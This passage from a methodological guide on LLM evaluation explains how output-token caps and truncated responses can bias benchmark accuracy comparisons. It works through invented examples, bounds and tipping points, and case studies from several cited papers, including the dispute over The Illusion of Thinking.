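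On MATH-500, the cap could not have lowered any of these models' scores by as much as 1 point. On AIME, Qwen3-8B (with thinking on) leads Olmo-3-Think-7B by 1.4 points, or 10 responses out of 720. But 66 of Qwen's responses and 82 of Olmo's reached the cap, so a higher cap could easily change which model leads. Averaging the truncation rate over all the benchmarks would hide the possible effect on AIME, because MATH-500 has more than five times as many problems. Althoubi therefore recommends reporting the rate separately for each dataset.

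### Why responses reach the limit

When a response is truncated, the model may still have been working towards an answer, or it may have been stuck. A higher output limit helps only in the first case.

| Cause | Typical sign | Effect of a higher cap |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | New steps appear right up to the end | The model can finish and may answer correctly |
| Repetition loop | The same text repeats at the end | Usually a longer loop |
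| Limit set by the provider or context window | The response stops below the requested cap | None, until someone raises the other limit |

The last cause is an actual output limit lower than the one the evaluator requested, which is easy to overlook because the evaluator's own settings look adequate. The prompt and response share the model's context limit, so longer prompts leave less room for reasoning. With a context limit of 32,768 tokens and a 5,000-token prompt, the response can have at most 27,768 tokens, even if the evaluator requests 32,768. A hosting provider may also apply a lower output limit than requested, as some of the GLM-5.2 endpoints in Artificial Analysis's tests did. Evaluators can detect both problems by comparing the token count of each truncated response with the requested cap.

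When the output limit is close to a model's normal response length, truncation usually happens because the model has not finished reasoning. On GSM8K, for example, most of Qwen3-8B's thinking responses that did not fit in 512 tokens led to a correct answer when the limit was 2,048. When the limit is far above the normal length, truncation is more likely to happen because the model is stuck in a loop.

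Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, checked this directly. Chen drew 30 responses to each MATH-500 problem from three models, with each developer's recommended sampling settings and a cap of 65,536 tokens. Of the 45,000 responses, only 31 reached the cap. Chen examined the last 4,096 tokens of each one and looked for a pattern that repeated at least every 2,048 tokens:

| Model | Accuracy | 99% of responses were shorter than | Reached the cap | Exact repetition at the end |
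|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 76.2% | 2,039 tokens | 6 | 3 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 96.1% | 18,096 tokens | 9 | 8 |
| Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 96.1% | 22,804 tokens | 16 | 14 |

Of the 31 responses, 25 ended in exact repetition, including four that repeated a single token. The other six also used very few distinct tokens near the end, so they may have been loops with small variations. Few of these responses would probably have finished with a higher output limit. Some might have, though, because five of the Llama model's long responses repeated themselves for a while and then ended normally.

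These loops occurred despite sampling, and they can take a long time when the cap is high. The Llama model finished 14,989 of its 15,000 requests in 31 minutes, and the last 11 took another 40 minutes. Chen had planned to include a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stopped its run after three hours because it was completing only about 1.2 requests a minute. Two of its eight trial responses had already reached the cap.

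Comparing average response length with how often responses reach the output limit can suggest loops, even if nobody has inspected the text. In Althoubi's GPQA results, Qwen3-8B averaged 1,922 tokens with thinking off, yet 2.3% of its responses reached the 32,768-token cap. With thinking on, it averaged 9,458 tokens, but only 0.2% of responses reached the cap. If long reasoning were the main cause of capped responses, thinking mode should have reached the cap more often. Loops are a more plausible explanation for the capped non-thinking responses, although Althoubi did not classify them.

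### Two questions that a capped run can answer

Accuracy within the cap counts truncated responses as wrong, whereas accuracy if allowed to finish depends on how they would have ended. If u is the share of truncated responses that would have ended with a correct answer, then

accuracy within the cap = F(b)·a_c

accuracy if allowed to finish = F(b)·a_c + (1 − F(b))·u

A run with a single cap measures accuracy within the cap but not accuracy with room to finish, because it does not measure u. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the run at 2,048 tokens makes it possible to estimate u. Accuracy was about 37% within the 512-token cap and about 93% with room to finish, so u was roughly (93 − 37) / 62.6, or 89%. The 56.9% that Nie and colleagues reported for 512 tokens includes truncated responses whose last number happened to be right, so it is too high for accuracy within the cap and far too low for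 accuracy with room to finish.

Two models that tie under a high output cap can differ under a lower one. In Chen's study, the two Nemotron models tied at 96.1% with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Chen then calculated how many correct answers a lower cap would have removed from the same responses. A cap of 8,192 tokens would have removed 4.6% of Nano's correct answers and 7.3% of Super's, giving Nano a lead of 2.5 to 3 percentage points. At 32,768 tokens, Nano would have lost two correct answers and Super five, out of more than 14,000 each. Nano is therefore the more accurate choice for an application that stops at 8,192 tokens, while the two are about equally accurate for one that allows 32,768.

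Counting a truncated response as wrong is appropriate when the cap is part of the task, such as when a product must answer within a fixed time or a competition limits the length of answers. In both cases the user gets no answer, even if the model would have found one later. Nie and colleagues study short caps because the cap controls how long a response takes and how much it costs.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten systems on whether statements about a contract follow from its text, contradict it or are not mentioned. The two local Qwen models had a limit of 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and labels together. If a model reached the limit before giving its labels, Zhang and colleagues counted the response as a failure of the configuration they were testing. This suits their purpose, because they also compared cost and response time, and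 a reader who chose one of these configurations would experience the same failures. However, such a failure would not show that the Qwen weights cannot label those contracts.

If the cap is part of the task, the evaluator should choose it from the user's requirement before seeing any scores and state it in the conclusion ("model A is more accurate within 8,192 tokens"). A limit in tokens may not match the requirement. The same cap allows some models more text than others because models split text into tokens differently, and large models usually take longer to generate each token. If the constraint is time or money, a limit in seconds or dollars is better.

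Evaluators often choose a cap for reasons unrelated to the task, such as keeping a default or running short of computing time. If they count truncated responses as wrong, measured accuracy reflects that choice as well as the model. The cause of the truncation also matters. A response that would loop forever is wrong with or without the cap, as long as the evaluator used the decoding settings that the claim is about. A response that was still making progress is wrong within the cap but may be right if allowed to finish. If a provider's hidden limit stopped the response, the failure comes from the provider's service and is weak evidence about the weights.

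### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The difference between the two measures was central to a public dispute in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had most of their token budget left. The paper concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down as problems become more complex.

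Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written with help from Claude Opus. The prompt had asked for every move, and the shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves. According to Lawsen, the models failed because the full list would not fit within the output limit, and in some responses they wrote that they were stopping to avoid excessive length. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models produced correct programs in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

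We can check how far the length of the list explains the failures. Suppose each move takes 10 tokens and the cap is 64,000, the budget that Shojaee and colleagues gave to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with little room for reasoning |
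| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

From 13 disks on, no model could have succeeded, however well it reasoned, so those failures are not evidence about reasoning. But accuracy had already collapsed by about 10 disks, where the list would have taken less than a sixth of the budget. A model could have written the list in both its reasoning and its answer and still had more than two-thirds of the budget left.

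Lawsen's program test doesn't settle the matter either, because writing a program that solves the puzzle is a different skill from carrying out a thousand moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues had found that giving the models the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the steps. Lawsen's point about responses that stop early still matters for evaluators, because a model that declines to write a long list ends its own response. The finish reason is then "stop", and the truncation rate doesn't count it. A long required answer can therefore lower a score even when no response is truncated.

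Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the competing explanations in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking models for the Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time, so that no single response had to contain the whole list. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, which is good evidence that the output limit was not the only cause.

River Crossing, another of the original puzzles, had a different flaw, which Lawsen had also pointed out. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models could not have passed those tests. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

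An output limit may also have lowered accuracy in *The Deterministic Horizon*, where Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that language models lose track of exact states over long sequences of steps. In their main test, a model had to rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items, with visible output capped at 8,192 tokens. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of the puzzles that needed at most 10 swaps and 6.6% of those that needed more than 50. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the cap may explain part of the decline on the longest puzzles, and that they did not record truncation rates for all their runs.

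The cap is unlikely to explain most of the decline. A list of 16 numbers and the swap that produced it take perhaps 50 tokens, so even a 60-step solution needs only about 3,000. Guo and colleagues sampled 2,880 responses to study the failures and excluded only 12 because of truncation or a timeout. However, any effect of the cap would favour their conclusion. They compare unaided models with models that can call a puzzle solver, and GPT-4o's responses averaged 1,847 tokens without the solver and 312 with it. The cap could therefore lower the unaided scores on long puzzles while leaving the scores with the solver almost unchanged. Saving the finish reason with every response would have shown how often truncation occurred at each puzzle length.

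## Does restricting the comparison to non-truncated responses remove the confound?

Evaluators often drop responses that reach the output cap and recalculate the scores from the rest. This gives completed-only accuracy, the share of correct answers among a model's own completed responses. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) did this for every score in their Markdown formatting benchmark because they regard truncated responses as artefacts of the token limit.

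Restricting the comparison to non-truncated responses is easy, because the results file usually already includes the finish reason and the evaluator only has to filter on it. The restriction also seems to address the confound directly, since if the cap lowers a model's score by cutting off its answers, we might expect the answers that finished to be unaffected.

But the cap also affects which questions remain. Hard questions tend to need longer responses, which reach the cap more often, so the questions a model completes are easier on average than the full set. If one model reaches the cap more often than the other, filtering scores it on easier questions. Truncation then still confounds the comparison, but in favour of the model whose score it previously lowered.

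### How the check can reverse a result

In an invented example, a benchmark has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Model A completes all 100. Model B completes the 60 easy questions and 10 of the hard ones, and reaches the cap on the other 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, correct out of completed | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Hard questions, correct out of completed | 20 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
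| Accuracy within the cap | 77% | 65% |
| Completed-only accuracy | 77% | 92.9% |
| Accuracy on the 70 questions that both completed | 94.3% | 92.9% |

A leads by 12 points within the cap, but B leads by almost 16 when only completed responses are counted. Yet B did no better than A on the questions that both completed. They tied on the easy ones, and of the ten hard questions that B completed, A got 9 right and B got 8.

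B's score of 92.9% is high because of which questions it completed. Easy questions make up 60% of A's completed responses and 86% of B's. With B's mix of questions, A would score 88.6% if its accuracy stayed at 95% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. A actually scores 94.3% on the 70 questions B completed, because the 10 hard questions among them tended to be easier than the other 30. A answered 9 of those 10 correctly, compared with 11 of the other 30.

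For the same reason, adjusting for labelled difficulty doesn't fix the comparison. Weighting B's accuracy by the original mix of questions gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%, which still puts B 12 points ahead of A. The adjustment assumes that B would do as well on the 30 hard questions it didn't finish as on the 10 it finished.

In Nie and colleagues' GSM8K results at a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B's thinking mode scores about 6 points higher than its non-thinking mode when only completed responses are counted. The two modes tie when both have room to finish, so the lead comes from which questions are counted.

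### Completion as an outcome of the model

In causal inference, whether a response finishes is a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment, here the choice of model, can affect. A question's difficulty affects both whether the response finishes and whether it is right. Both models start with the same questions, but once we keep only completed responses, the remaining questions can differ in difficulty between the models, and the difference in scores no longer reflects the models alone.

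Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, makes this argument about questions that a model declines to answer. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write in a different style and then gave it safety training against social bias. The test included 8,139 questions that invite a stereotyped guess but don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". A common measure of bias on such tests is the share of stereotyped answers among the questions that the model did answer.

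| Stereotyped answers as a share of | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| All questions with a readable response | 17.16% | 6.70% |
| The questions that the model answered | 86.23% | 93.04% |
| The 564 questions answered both times | 93.4% | 92.9% |

In the first row, safety training cut stereotyped answers by more than half. In the second, it seems to have made the model more biased. Han tracked individual questions to find out why. Of the 1,397 stereotyped answers before safety training, 827 became "unknown" and 517 stayed the same, while only 11 questions went from "unknown" to a stereotyped answer. Answers that went against the stereotype fell even more sharply, from 223 to 40. The stereotyped share rose almost entirely because the model stopped giving most of the answers that went against the stereotype, since it gave few new stereotyped ones.

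The last row, calculated from Han's counts, compares the same questions before and after. On those questions, the apparent rise of 6.8 points becomes a fall of half a point.

Han's questions were excluded because the model abstained, so the argument applies to truncation only by analogy. In both cases, though, each model's behavior affects which responses remain after filtering, and careful reporting can't remove that effect.

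The Jaccard index measures how much the two sets overlap. It divides the number of questions in both sets by the number in at least one of them, so it is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. For the answered questions, the index was 0.346 between the model before and after safety training, and 0.860 between the original model and the style-trained one. In the invented example, A completed 100 questions and B completed 70 of the same ones, so the index is 0.70. An evaluator can calculate the index from the finish reasons alone.

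Adjusting statistically for response length has the same flaw, because length is also an outcome of the model. Han ran into this when measuring how often models include standard risk warnings in answers about investments. The style-trained model gave far shorter responses than the original and was about 22 points less likely to include a given warning. A regression that controlled for length reversed the sign of this difference, and Han discarded it. Instead, Han told both models how long their responses should be. At targets of 400 and 800 characters, the style-trained model was still 3 to 5 points behind, while at 100 and 200 characters there was no clear difference. Assigning the length avoids the selection problem because the model's behaviour doesn't decide which group a response belongs to. (None of these responses reached the output cap, which Han had set high so that it couldn't cut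 off a warning at the end.)

### Comparing only the questions that every model completed

The jointly completed set contains the questions on which every compared model completed its response. In the invented example, the set is the 70 questions that B completed, and A leads on them by one question (94.3% to 92.9%). Comparing models on this set is much better than comparing their completed-only accuracies, because both models answer the same questions and neither benefits from an easier mix. The evaluator can also compare answers question by question, which reduces the uncertainty in the accuracy gap.

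But the hard questions are still missing. The result in the example is evidence that A and B are about equally accurate on questions that both can finish within the cap, but we can't infer from it how B would do on the other 30. B would finish one point behind A overall if it got 11 of them right, as A did, and 13 points ahead if it got 25 right.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, describe a real case in which the jointly completed set left almost no room for a difference between conditions. They tested whether seeing a related problem helps a model solve competition mathematics. DeepSeek-v4-flash attempted 210 problems, with a cap of 32,768 tokens, under three conditions: alone, with a misleading problem that only looked similar, and with an equivalent problem and its solution. In every condition, about 31% of responses were truncated and accuracy was between 67% and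 70%.

The model finished 127 of the 210 problems in all three conditions. Its accuracy on those problems was between 97.6% and 100%, so it missed at most three in any condition. The conditions were therefore almost certain to score about the same, however much the extra solution might help on harder problems. Working alone, the model finished 146 problems and got 144 right. Rashid and Kellis conclude that the overall accuracy of 69.5% mostly measured how often a solution fitted within the cap.

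The full results don't suggest that the solution helped within the cap either. With it, the model solved 10 of the 64 problems it had failed alone, but failed 13 of the 146 it had solved. This is partly because the model had little room to improve on the jointly completed problems. It is unclear whether the solution would help on the rest with a higher cap.

The jointly completed set also shrinks as models are added, and the model with the most truncated responses largely determines what is left. Of the 2,160 prompts in LatentMD's main test, all nine models gave usable responses to 1,868. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave usable responses to only 1,895, so the other eight models removed just 27 more. Anyone comparing two of those eight would do better to use the prompts both completed, since Gemini's long responses are irrelevant to the difference between them.

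Whether a response finishes can also vary between runs, because hardware and batch size affect response length even under greedy decoding. A question can therefore be in the jointly completed set in one run and not in the next. With several samples per question, the evaluator has to decide whether a question counts as completed if only some samples finish.

Keeping only the completed samples brings back the selection problem within a single question. Suppose model B finishes half its attempts at a question and gets 90% of those right, but would get only 50% of the longer attempts right if they could finish. The completed samples would then give an accuracy of 90%, when the model's accuracy with every attempt finished would be 70%. This could realistically happen, because longer responses are more often wrong even among those that finish. Keeping only questions where every sample finishes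 avoids mixing completed and truncated attempts, but removes even more of the hard questions.

### When leaving out truncated responses is informative

Write t for the truncation rate, a_c for completed-only accuracy and u, as before, for the share of truncated responses that would have ended with a correct answer. Then

completed-only accuracy − accuracy if allowed to finish = t·(a_c − u)

In the invented example, t is 30% and a_c is 92.9%. If B would answer 11 of its 30 unfinished questions correctly, u is 36.7% and the error is 0.30 × 56.2, or about 17 points. B's accuracy would be 76%.

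The error can't be larger than the truncation rate t, whatever the truncated responses would have contained, so it is small when truncation is rare. If 0.5% of responses are truncated, accuracy on the completed ones is within half a percentage point of what it would be if every response had been allowed to finish, which is close enough for most comparisons.

It is also small if truncation is unrelated to difficulty and correctness, because u is then close to a_c. This might happen if a provider's server drops connections at random, but it is unlikely when responses hit a token limit, since length usually depends on difficulty.

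Finally, the errors of two models can cancel out if both their truncation rates and their values of a_c − u are similar. To see why similar truncation rates aren't enough, suppose two models each have a truncation rate of 10% and a completed-only accuracy of 90%. One model's truncated responses are all repetition loops that would never reach an answer, so its accuracy if allowed to finish is 81%. The other model was still making progress and would get 80% of its truncated responses right, so its accuracy is 89%. The two models tie on completed-only accuracy because the filter removes both the loops and the unfinished reasoning.

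#### Truncation that is rare overall but common for one model

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse to help users gain power or take it from others. It capped responses at 5,000 tokens, and 2,194 of 495,936 (0.44%) reached the cap. Swahili accounted for 45% of these truncated responses but less than 4% of all responses. Most of the truncated Swahili responses came from Amazon's nova-2-lite, which reached the cap in 85% of its Swahili responses, and NVIDIA's nemotron-3.5-lightning, which reached it in 25%.

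Martorell and colleagues left out truncated responses to Swahili requests to take power from someone else, and the average refusal rate hardly changed, falling from 26.6% to 25.4%. This is a good use of the check because truncation was most common for these requests.

They also argue that truncation matters little because it affects only 0.44% of responses. This argument is weaker for claims about Swahili, where 5.4% of responses were truncated, and it fails for nova-2-lite, where excluding truncated responses would leave only 115 of 768 in Swahili. Martorell and colleagues left both models out of their comparison of languages. They report that including the two models changes which individual languages differ significantly from the average, but not the overall conclusions.

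Across all the requests that involved power, the automated judge marked 56% of the truncated Swahili responses as refusals, compared with 17% of the rest. This may be because the judge was told to count a response with no useful content as a refusal, and a repetition loop has none. It makes sense to leave out such responses when measuring how often models decline to help, but they should stay in when measuring how often Swahili speakers get help, because these users got none.

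#### Truncation concentrated in one model

Lee and Kang had a good reason to exclude truncated responses. Markdown marks the start and end of a code block with lines of special characters called fences, and LatentMD tests whether these fences match up. A response cut off inside a block has no closing fence, so the scoring program would count an error against the model that the cap may have caused.

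The cap was 7,168 tokens, and 608 of 37,611 responses reached it. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 503 responses this way, or 12% of its total, while every other model lost less than 1%. Gemini's responses were two to three times as long as those of GPT-4o and Claude-Sonnet-4, and it sometimes repeated a single character until it reached the cap.

The exclusions can't have much effect on LatentMD's main result, which is that 38.0% of responses had acceptable content but broken fences. Only 1.6% of the responses behind that figure are missing, so it could change by at most 1.6 points. Gemini's own score is less certain because the filter changed its mix of languages. On the main prompts, the filter removed 26% of Gemini's responses about Go and 22% of those about JavaScript, but only 4% of those about Markdown, where this kind of failure was least common.

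That change matters little. If Gemini failed at the nine-model average rate in each language, losing these responses would lower its overall failure rate by only about 0.3 points. Selection within each language could cause a larger bias, because the truncated responses were the longest and a long document has more fences that could be wrong.

Lee and Kang also ran Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite but left it out of the main analysis because 19.2% of its responses reached the cap and too few remained for a fair comparison. Leaving it out avoids a misleading score, but readers of the main results don't see that the model often failed to finish. They released the model's individual results separately.

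#### A large change in accuracy that leaves the conclusion intact

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) asked OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 to add pairs of binary numbers with 8 to 128 digits each. With medium reasoning effort, between 3% and 25% of its responses were truncated, depending on how the prompt presented the numbers and the order required for the answer. Altabaa and colleagues counted truncated responses as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some intermediate lengths.

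A change that large means truncation was far more common at some sizes than the overall rates suggest. If truncated responses count as wrong, accuracy is (1 − t)·a_c, where t is the fraction of responses truncated and a_c is the accuracy on the rest. Leaving out the truncated responses raises accuracy to a_c, a rise of t·a_c. Since a_c is at most 1, the rise can't exceed t, so at least 58% of responses must have reached the cap at the size with the largest rise.

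Even so, the exclusion changed none of Altabaa and colleagues' conclusions. They grade a task as easy if the model gets at least 90% right at the largest size, and hard otherwise. Truncation was most common at intermediate sizes, so the grades were the same with or without the truncated responses. The shape of the accuracy curve is much less reliable. For three of the four formats, accuracy fell and then recovered as the numbers grew, which Altabaa and colleagues attribute to truncation.

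#### Truncation that differs between the conditions

Before their main experiment, Rashid and Kellis ran a pilot with six conditions, in which 49.6% of the responses were truncated. The rate was 38.6% when the model worked alone and 50% to 53% when it also received another problem. When the model received the right related problem, the reported accuracy was 63.6%, while accuracy among completed responses was 82.9%.

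The 82.9% score doesn't remove the confound, because the model finished fewer problems with the extra material than without it. The problems that remained were probably easier, so the filter would exaggerate any benefit of the material. The difference in truncation rates makes the conditions hard to compare, even though the solver was the same.

The 63.6% is also hard to interpret. At most half the responses in this condition finished, so they contributed no more than 0.50 × 82.9, or about 41 points. If both figures cover the same responses, the graders must have marked more than 40% of the truncated ones as correct. In that case, at most about 41% of all responses finished within the cap and were correct, and neither published figure measures that share.

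Rashid and Kellis rejected the pilot instead of trying to correct it. In the main experiment, truncation was still common but nearly equal across the three conditions, which made the comparison fairer. However, the completed problems differed between conditions. Each condition completed 144 to 146 problems, but only 127 were completed in all three.

### Using a restricted comparison

Comparing the other model's accuracy on the kept and dropped questions can show whether a filter has removed the hard ones. In the invented example, A correctly answered 94% of the 70 questions that B completed, but only 37% of the 30 that B didn't. A gap that large means B's truncation depends heavily on difficulty, so its completed-only accuracy will probably be too high. If A had scored about the same on both groups, the filter would be less worrying. This test needs no new responses, but it works poorly if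 both models reach the cap on the same questions.

The filter should use the finish reason, because a program may find an answer in a response that never finished. Rashid and Kellis had GLM-5.2 judge which of ten problems used the same method as another. They left out the whole condition in which the model reasoned step by step. In that condition, 63.3% of the 2,000 responses were truncated, but the program still extracted a choice from them.

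It also helps to read a sample of the responses the filter removes. In Han's study, the scoring program could not read 148 of the safety-trained model's responses to the ambiguous questions. Han checked the text and found that the model had chosen an option in 42 of them, and that 34 of those choices were stereotyped. Han had considered counting all unreadable responses as going against the stereotype, which would have been wrong for most of these 42.

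Results should show how much they depend on the choice of denominator. Han repeated the safety training with two other random seeds and measured how much the rate of stereotyped answers varied between the three models. The spread was 1.5 points on the questions that all three answered readably, 1.7 points on each model's own readable responses and 1.9 points on all the questions asked, so the choice hardly matters there. In the invented example, the choice changes which model leads. A leads by 1.4 points with the first denominator, B by 15.9 with the second and A by 12 with the third.

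An evaluator with those results could report that A is more accurate within the cap, and that the two models are about equally accurate on the 70 questions both completed. B's 15.9-point lead is not evidence that B is better, because it compares B's answers to 70 mostly easy questions with A's answers to all 100. Filtering the completed responses cannot show whether B would overtake A under a higher cap, because that depends on the 30 responses B did not finish.

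## Which other checks show whether truncation decides the result?

In the 100-question example, model A finished every response and got 77 right. Model B got 65 right and reached the cap on 30 questions. Some checks use only the saved results to calculate how many more correct answers B would need to overtake A. Others generate more text to measure B's actual gain.

### Worst-case bounds

Write s for the share of questions that a model gets right when truncated responses earn no credit, and t for its truncation rate. If every truncated response would have ended wrong, the model's accuracy if allowed to finish is s. If every one would have ended right, it is s + t. The gap A − B with both models allowed to finish therefore lies between

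s_A − (s_B + t_B) and (s_A + t_A) − s_B

In the example, A's lead without the cap lies between 77 − (65 + 30) = −18 points and 77 − 65 = +12 points, so either model could be ahead. A would be certain to stay ahead only if its lead within the cap were larger than B's truncation rate.

The calculation needs no new model runs and assumes nothing about how the truncated responses would have ended, though it does assume that a higher token limit would not change the completed responses. The range is as wide as the two truncation rates added together, and its ends are often implausible. The tipping point is therefore also useful. It is the number of truncated responses that would have to end correctly for the order to change. B would draw level with A if it got 12 of its 30 truncated questions right. A got 11 of those 30 right, so 12 is quite plausible, and an evaluator should not report that A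 is the stronger model.

When both models have truncated responses, whether a higher token cap would change their ranking depends on how many of each model's truncated responses would have ended up correct. On Althoubi's AIME problems, Qwen3-8B with thinking on led Olmo-3-Think-7B by 10 correct responses out of 720, with 66 of its own responses truncated and 82 of Olmo's. If the truncated responses earned no credit, Qwen's lead with a higher cap could be anywhere from −10.0 to +10.6 percentage points. If the same share of each model's truncated responses would have been correct, Olmo would overtake Qwen only if that share were above 62.5%. Such a high share is unlikely because, with a cap as high as 32,768 tokens, many truncated responses are probably loops. Olmo could still overtake Qwen if a larger share of its truncated responses would have been correct, for example 30% compared with 10%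 of Qwen's.

#### Two studies that publish bounds

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to act on a request, ask a question first or propose relaxing an impossible requirement. After several retries, 185 of the 8,640 responses from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B were still truncated. The model's accuracy was 83.46% with those responses counted as wrong and would be 85.60% if all were right.

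On the 4,320 tasks that Claude-5-Sonnet also answered, GPT-OSS-120B would have scored between 83.54% and 85.67%, depending on how its truncated responses would have ended. Claude finished every response and scored 87.25%, so it leads by at least 1.58 points.

The order is less certain on the largest tasks, where most of the truncation occurred. GPT-OSS-120B got 80.8% of these 1,440 tasks right and had 77 truncated. Counting all 77 as correct gives an upper bound of 86.2%, above Claude's 85.3%. To match Claude, it would need to get 64 of the 77 (83%) right, a rate slightly below its 85.4% accuracy on the large tasks it completed. The truncated tasks were probably harder than the rest, because most truncation in the full set occurred on tasks that involved allocating objects to people. Claude scored 80% on that type of task, compared with more than 93% on choosing apartments or scheduling meetings.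 Claude therefore probably leads on the largest tasks too, although the bounds allow either order.

Li and colleagues also report how often a model got all six tasks in a related group right. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 502 of 1,440 groups, or 34.9%. Truncation affected 144 groups, but 120 of those already contained a wrong answer, so at most 24 more could have succeeded, which would have raised the score to 36.5%. Leaving out all 144 affected groups gives 502 of 1,296, or 38.7%, which is higher than that maximum because it also removes the 120 groups that had already failed.

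If wrong answers lose marks, the bounds must use the lowest and highest marks a response could get. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. All twelve versions of small open models in the main test scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

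The cap of 256 tokens cut off up to 11.2% of a model's replies. Moon rescored all the truncated replies as abstentions and then as wrong, and every model stayed below zero both times. The final version of OLMo 3, which came closest to zero, scored −0.14 with truncated replies counted as abstentions and −0.48 with them counted as wrong. The −0.14 is not an upper bound, because a truncated reply might have been right, but giving OLMo 3 a full mark for each one would raise its score only to about −0.03.

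How truncated replies were counted mattered more for OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model that left 17 of 100 replies unfinished. It scored −0.43 when those replies were counted as abstentions and −0.94 when they were counted as wrong. An intermediate training checkpoint of SmolLM3 scored +0.158, higher than any of the twelve, because 99% of its replies were truncated and the grader treated most replies as abstentions. Moon does not count this score as a success.

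#### Narrowing the range

Bounds on accuracy are useless when nearly every response is truncated. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists two large open models, from the Qwen and Kimi families, that averaged exactly 2,048 tokens per response on AIME and scored 0%. The average suggests that the cap was 2,048 tokens and that virtually every response reached it. If so, their accuracy without the cap could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The researchers evaluated their own models with a cap of 8,192 tokens, and one with 4 billion parameters averaged 2,253 tokens and scored 33.3%. These figures can't show whether it is better at the problems than the two large models.

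Reading the truncated responses can narrow the range. If the claim is about the decoding settings used in the test, a response stuck in exact repetition can count as wrong. Suppose 15 of B's 30 truncated responses are stuck this way. The lower end of the range then rises from −18 to −3 points, and B needs 12 of the remaining 15 to be correct to tie, which is much less likely than 12 of 30.

Some truncated responses already contain the answer. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which models had to give the current value of a quantity after the experimenters hid an outdated record from their stored context. The Gemma models reached the 256-token cap in 117 of 120 answers, but in 103 of those they gave the complete correct quantity and then kept writing. Zhou and colleagues counted these 103 answers as failures because they were also testing whether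 the model stops. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can find the answer could give credit for a clearly stated final answer, as long as the same rule applies to every model.

#### Why multiplying truncation by the pass-rate gap is not a worst case

An evaluator might also multiply a model's truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between its completed and truncated responses. Suppose 20% of responses are truncated, the model passes on 60% of the completed ones, and the scoring program marks 40% of the truncated ones as correct. The product is 0.20 × (60 − 40), or 4 percentage points.

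Multiplying the share of truncated responses by the gap in pass rate between completed and truncated responses gives how much the score would rise if the truncated responses were as accurate as the completed ones. If all the truncated responses would have ended correctly, the score would rise by 12 points, and if none would have, it would fall by 8. The product can be zero, when the two pass rates match, even though nobody knows how the truncated responses would have ended. It is a rough estimate under one assumption, and calling it a worst case would make the result look less sensitive to truncation than it is.

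### Raising the cap

A higher cap lets more responses finish, so they can be scored instead of guessed at. Suppose doubling the cap lets B finish 25 of its 30 truncated responses, and 15 of those are right. B now has 80 right answers and 5 truncated responses, while A still has 77 right answers. The gap A − B lies between 77 − 85 = −8 and 77 − 80 = −3 points, so B is ahead whether the last five are right or wrong.

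Accuracy alone can mislead an evaluator who follows the usual advice to keep raising the cap until accuracy levels off. When Verma raised the cap for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 64 to 128 tokens, accuracy rose by less than 3 points, which might have looked like a plateau, but it rose by another 47 points at 256 tokens. At 128 tokens, 99% of responses were truncated, a clear sign that accuracy had not levelled off. An evaluator can stop raising the cap when too few truncated responses remain to change the conclusion, or when reading the remaining ones shows that nearly all are loops.

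Any change in the result after raising the cap also needs to be compared with ordinary variation between runs. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied which mathematics problems are hard for Qwen2.5-0.5B, defined as those it solves in at most 10% of attempts. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,023 problems at a cap of 1,024 tokens, then repeated this at 5,120 tokens with everything else unchanged. Truncation fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. Raising the cap changed the set of hard problems no more than repeating the run did, with a Jaccard index of 0.898 between the two caps and 0.877 between two runs at the same cap.

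That is good evidence that the shorter cap didn't decide which problems counted as hard in this evaluation. But Chakma and colleagues also used the shorter cap in training and did not repeat the training with the longer one, so a check on the evaluation can't rule out that the cap affected what the model learned.

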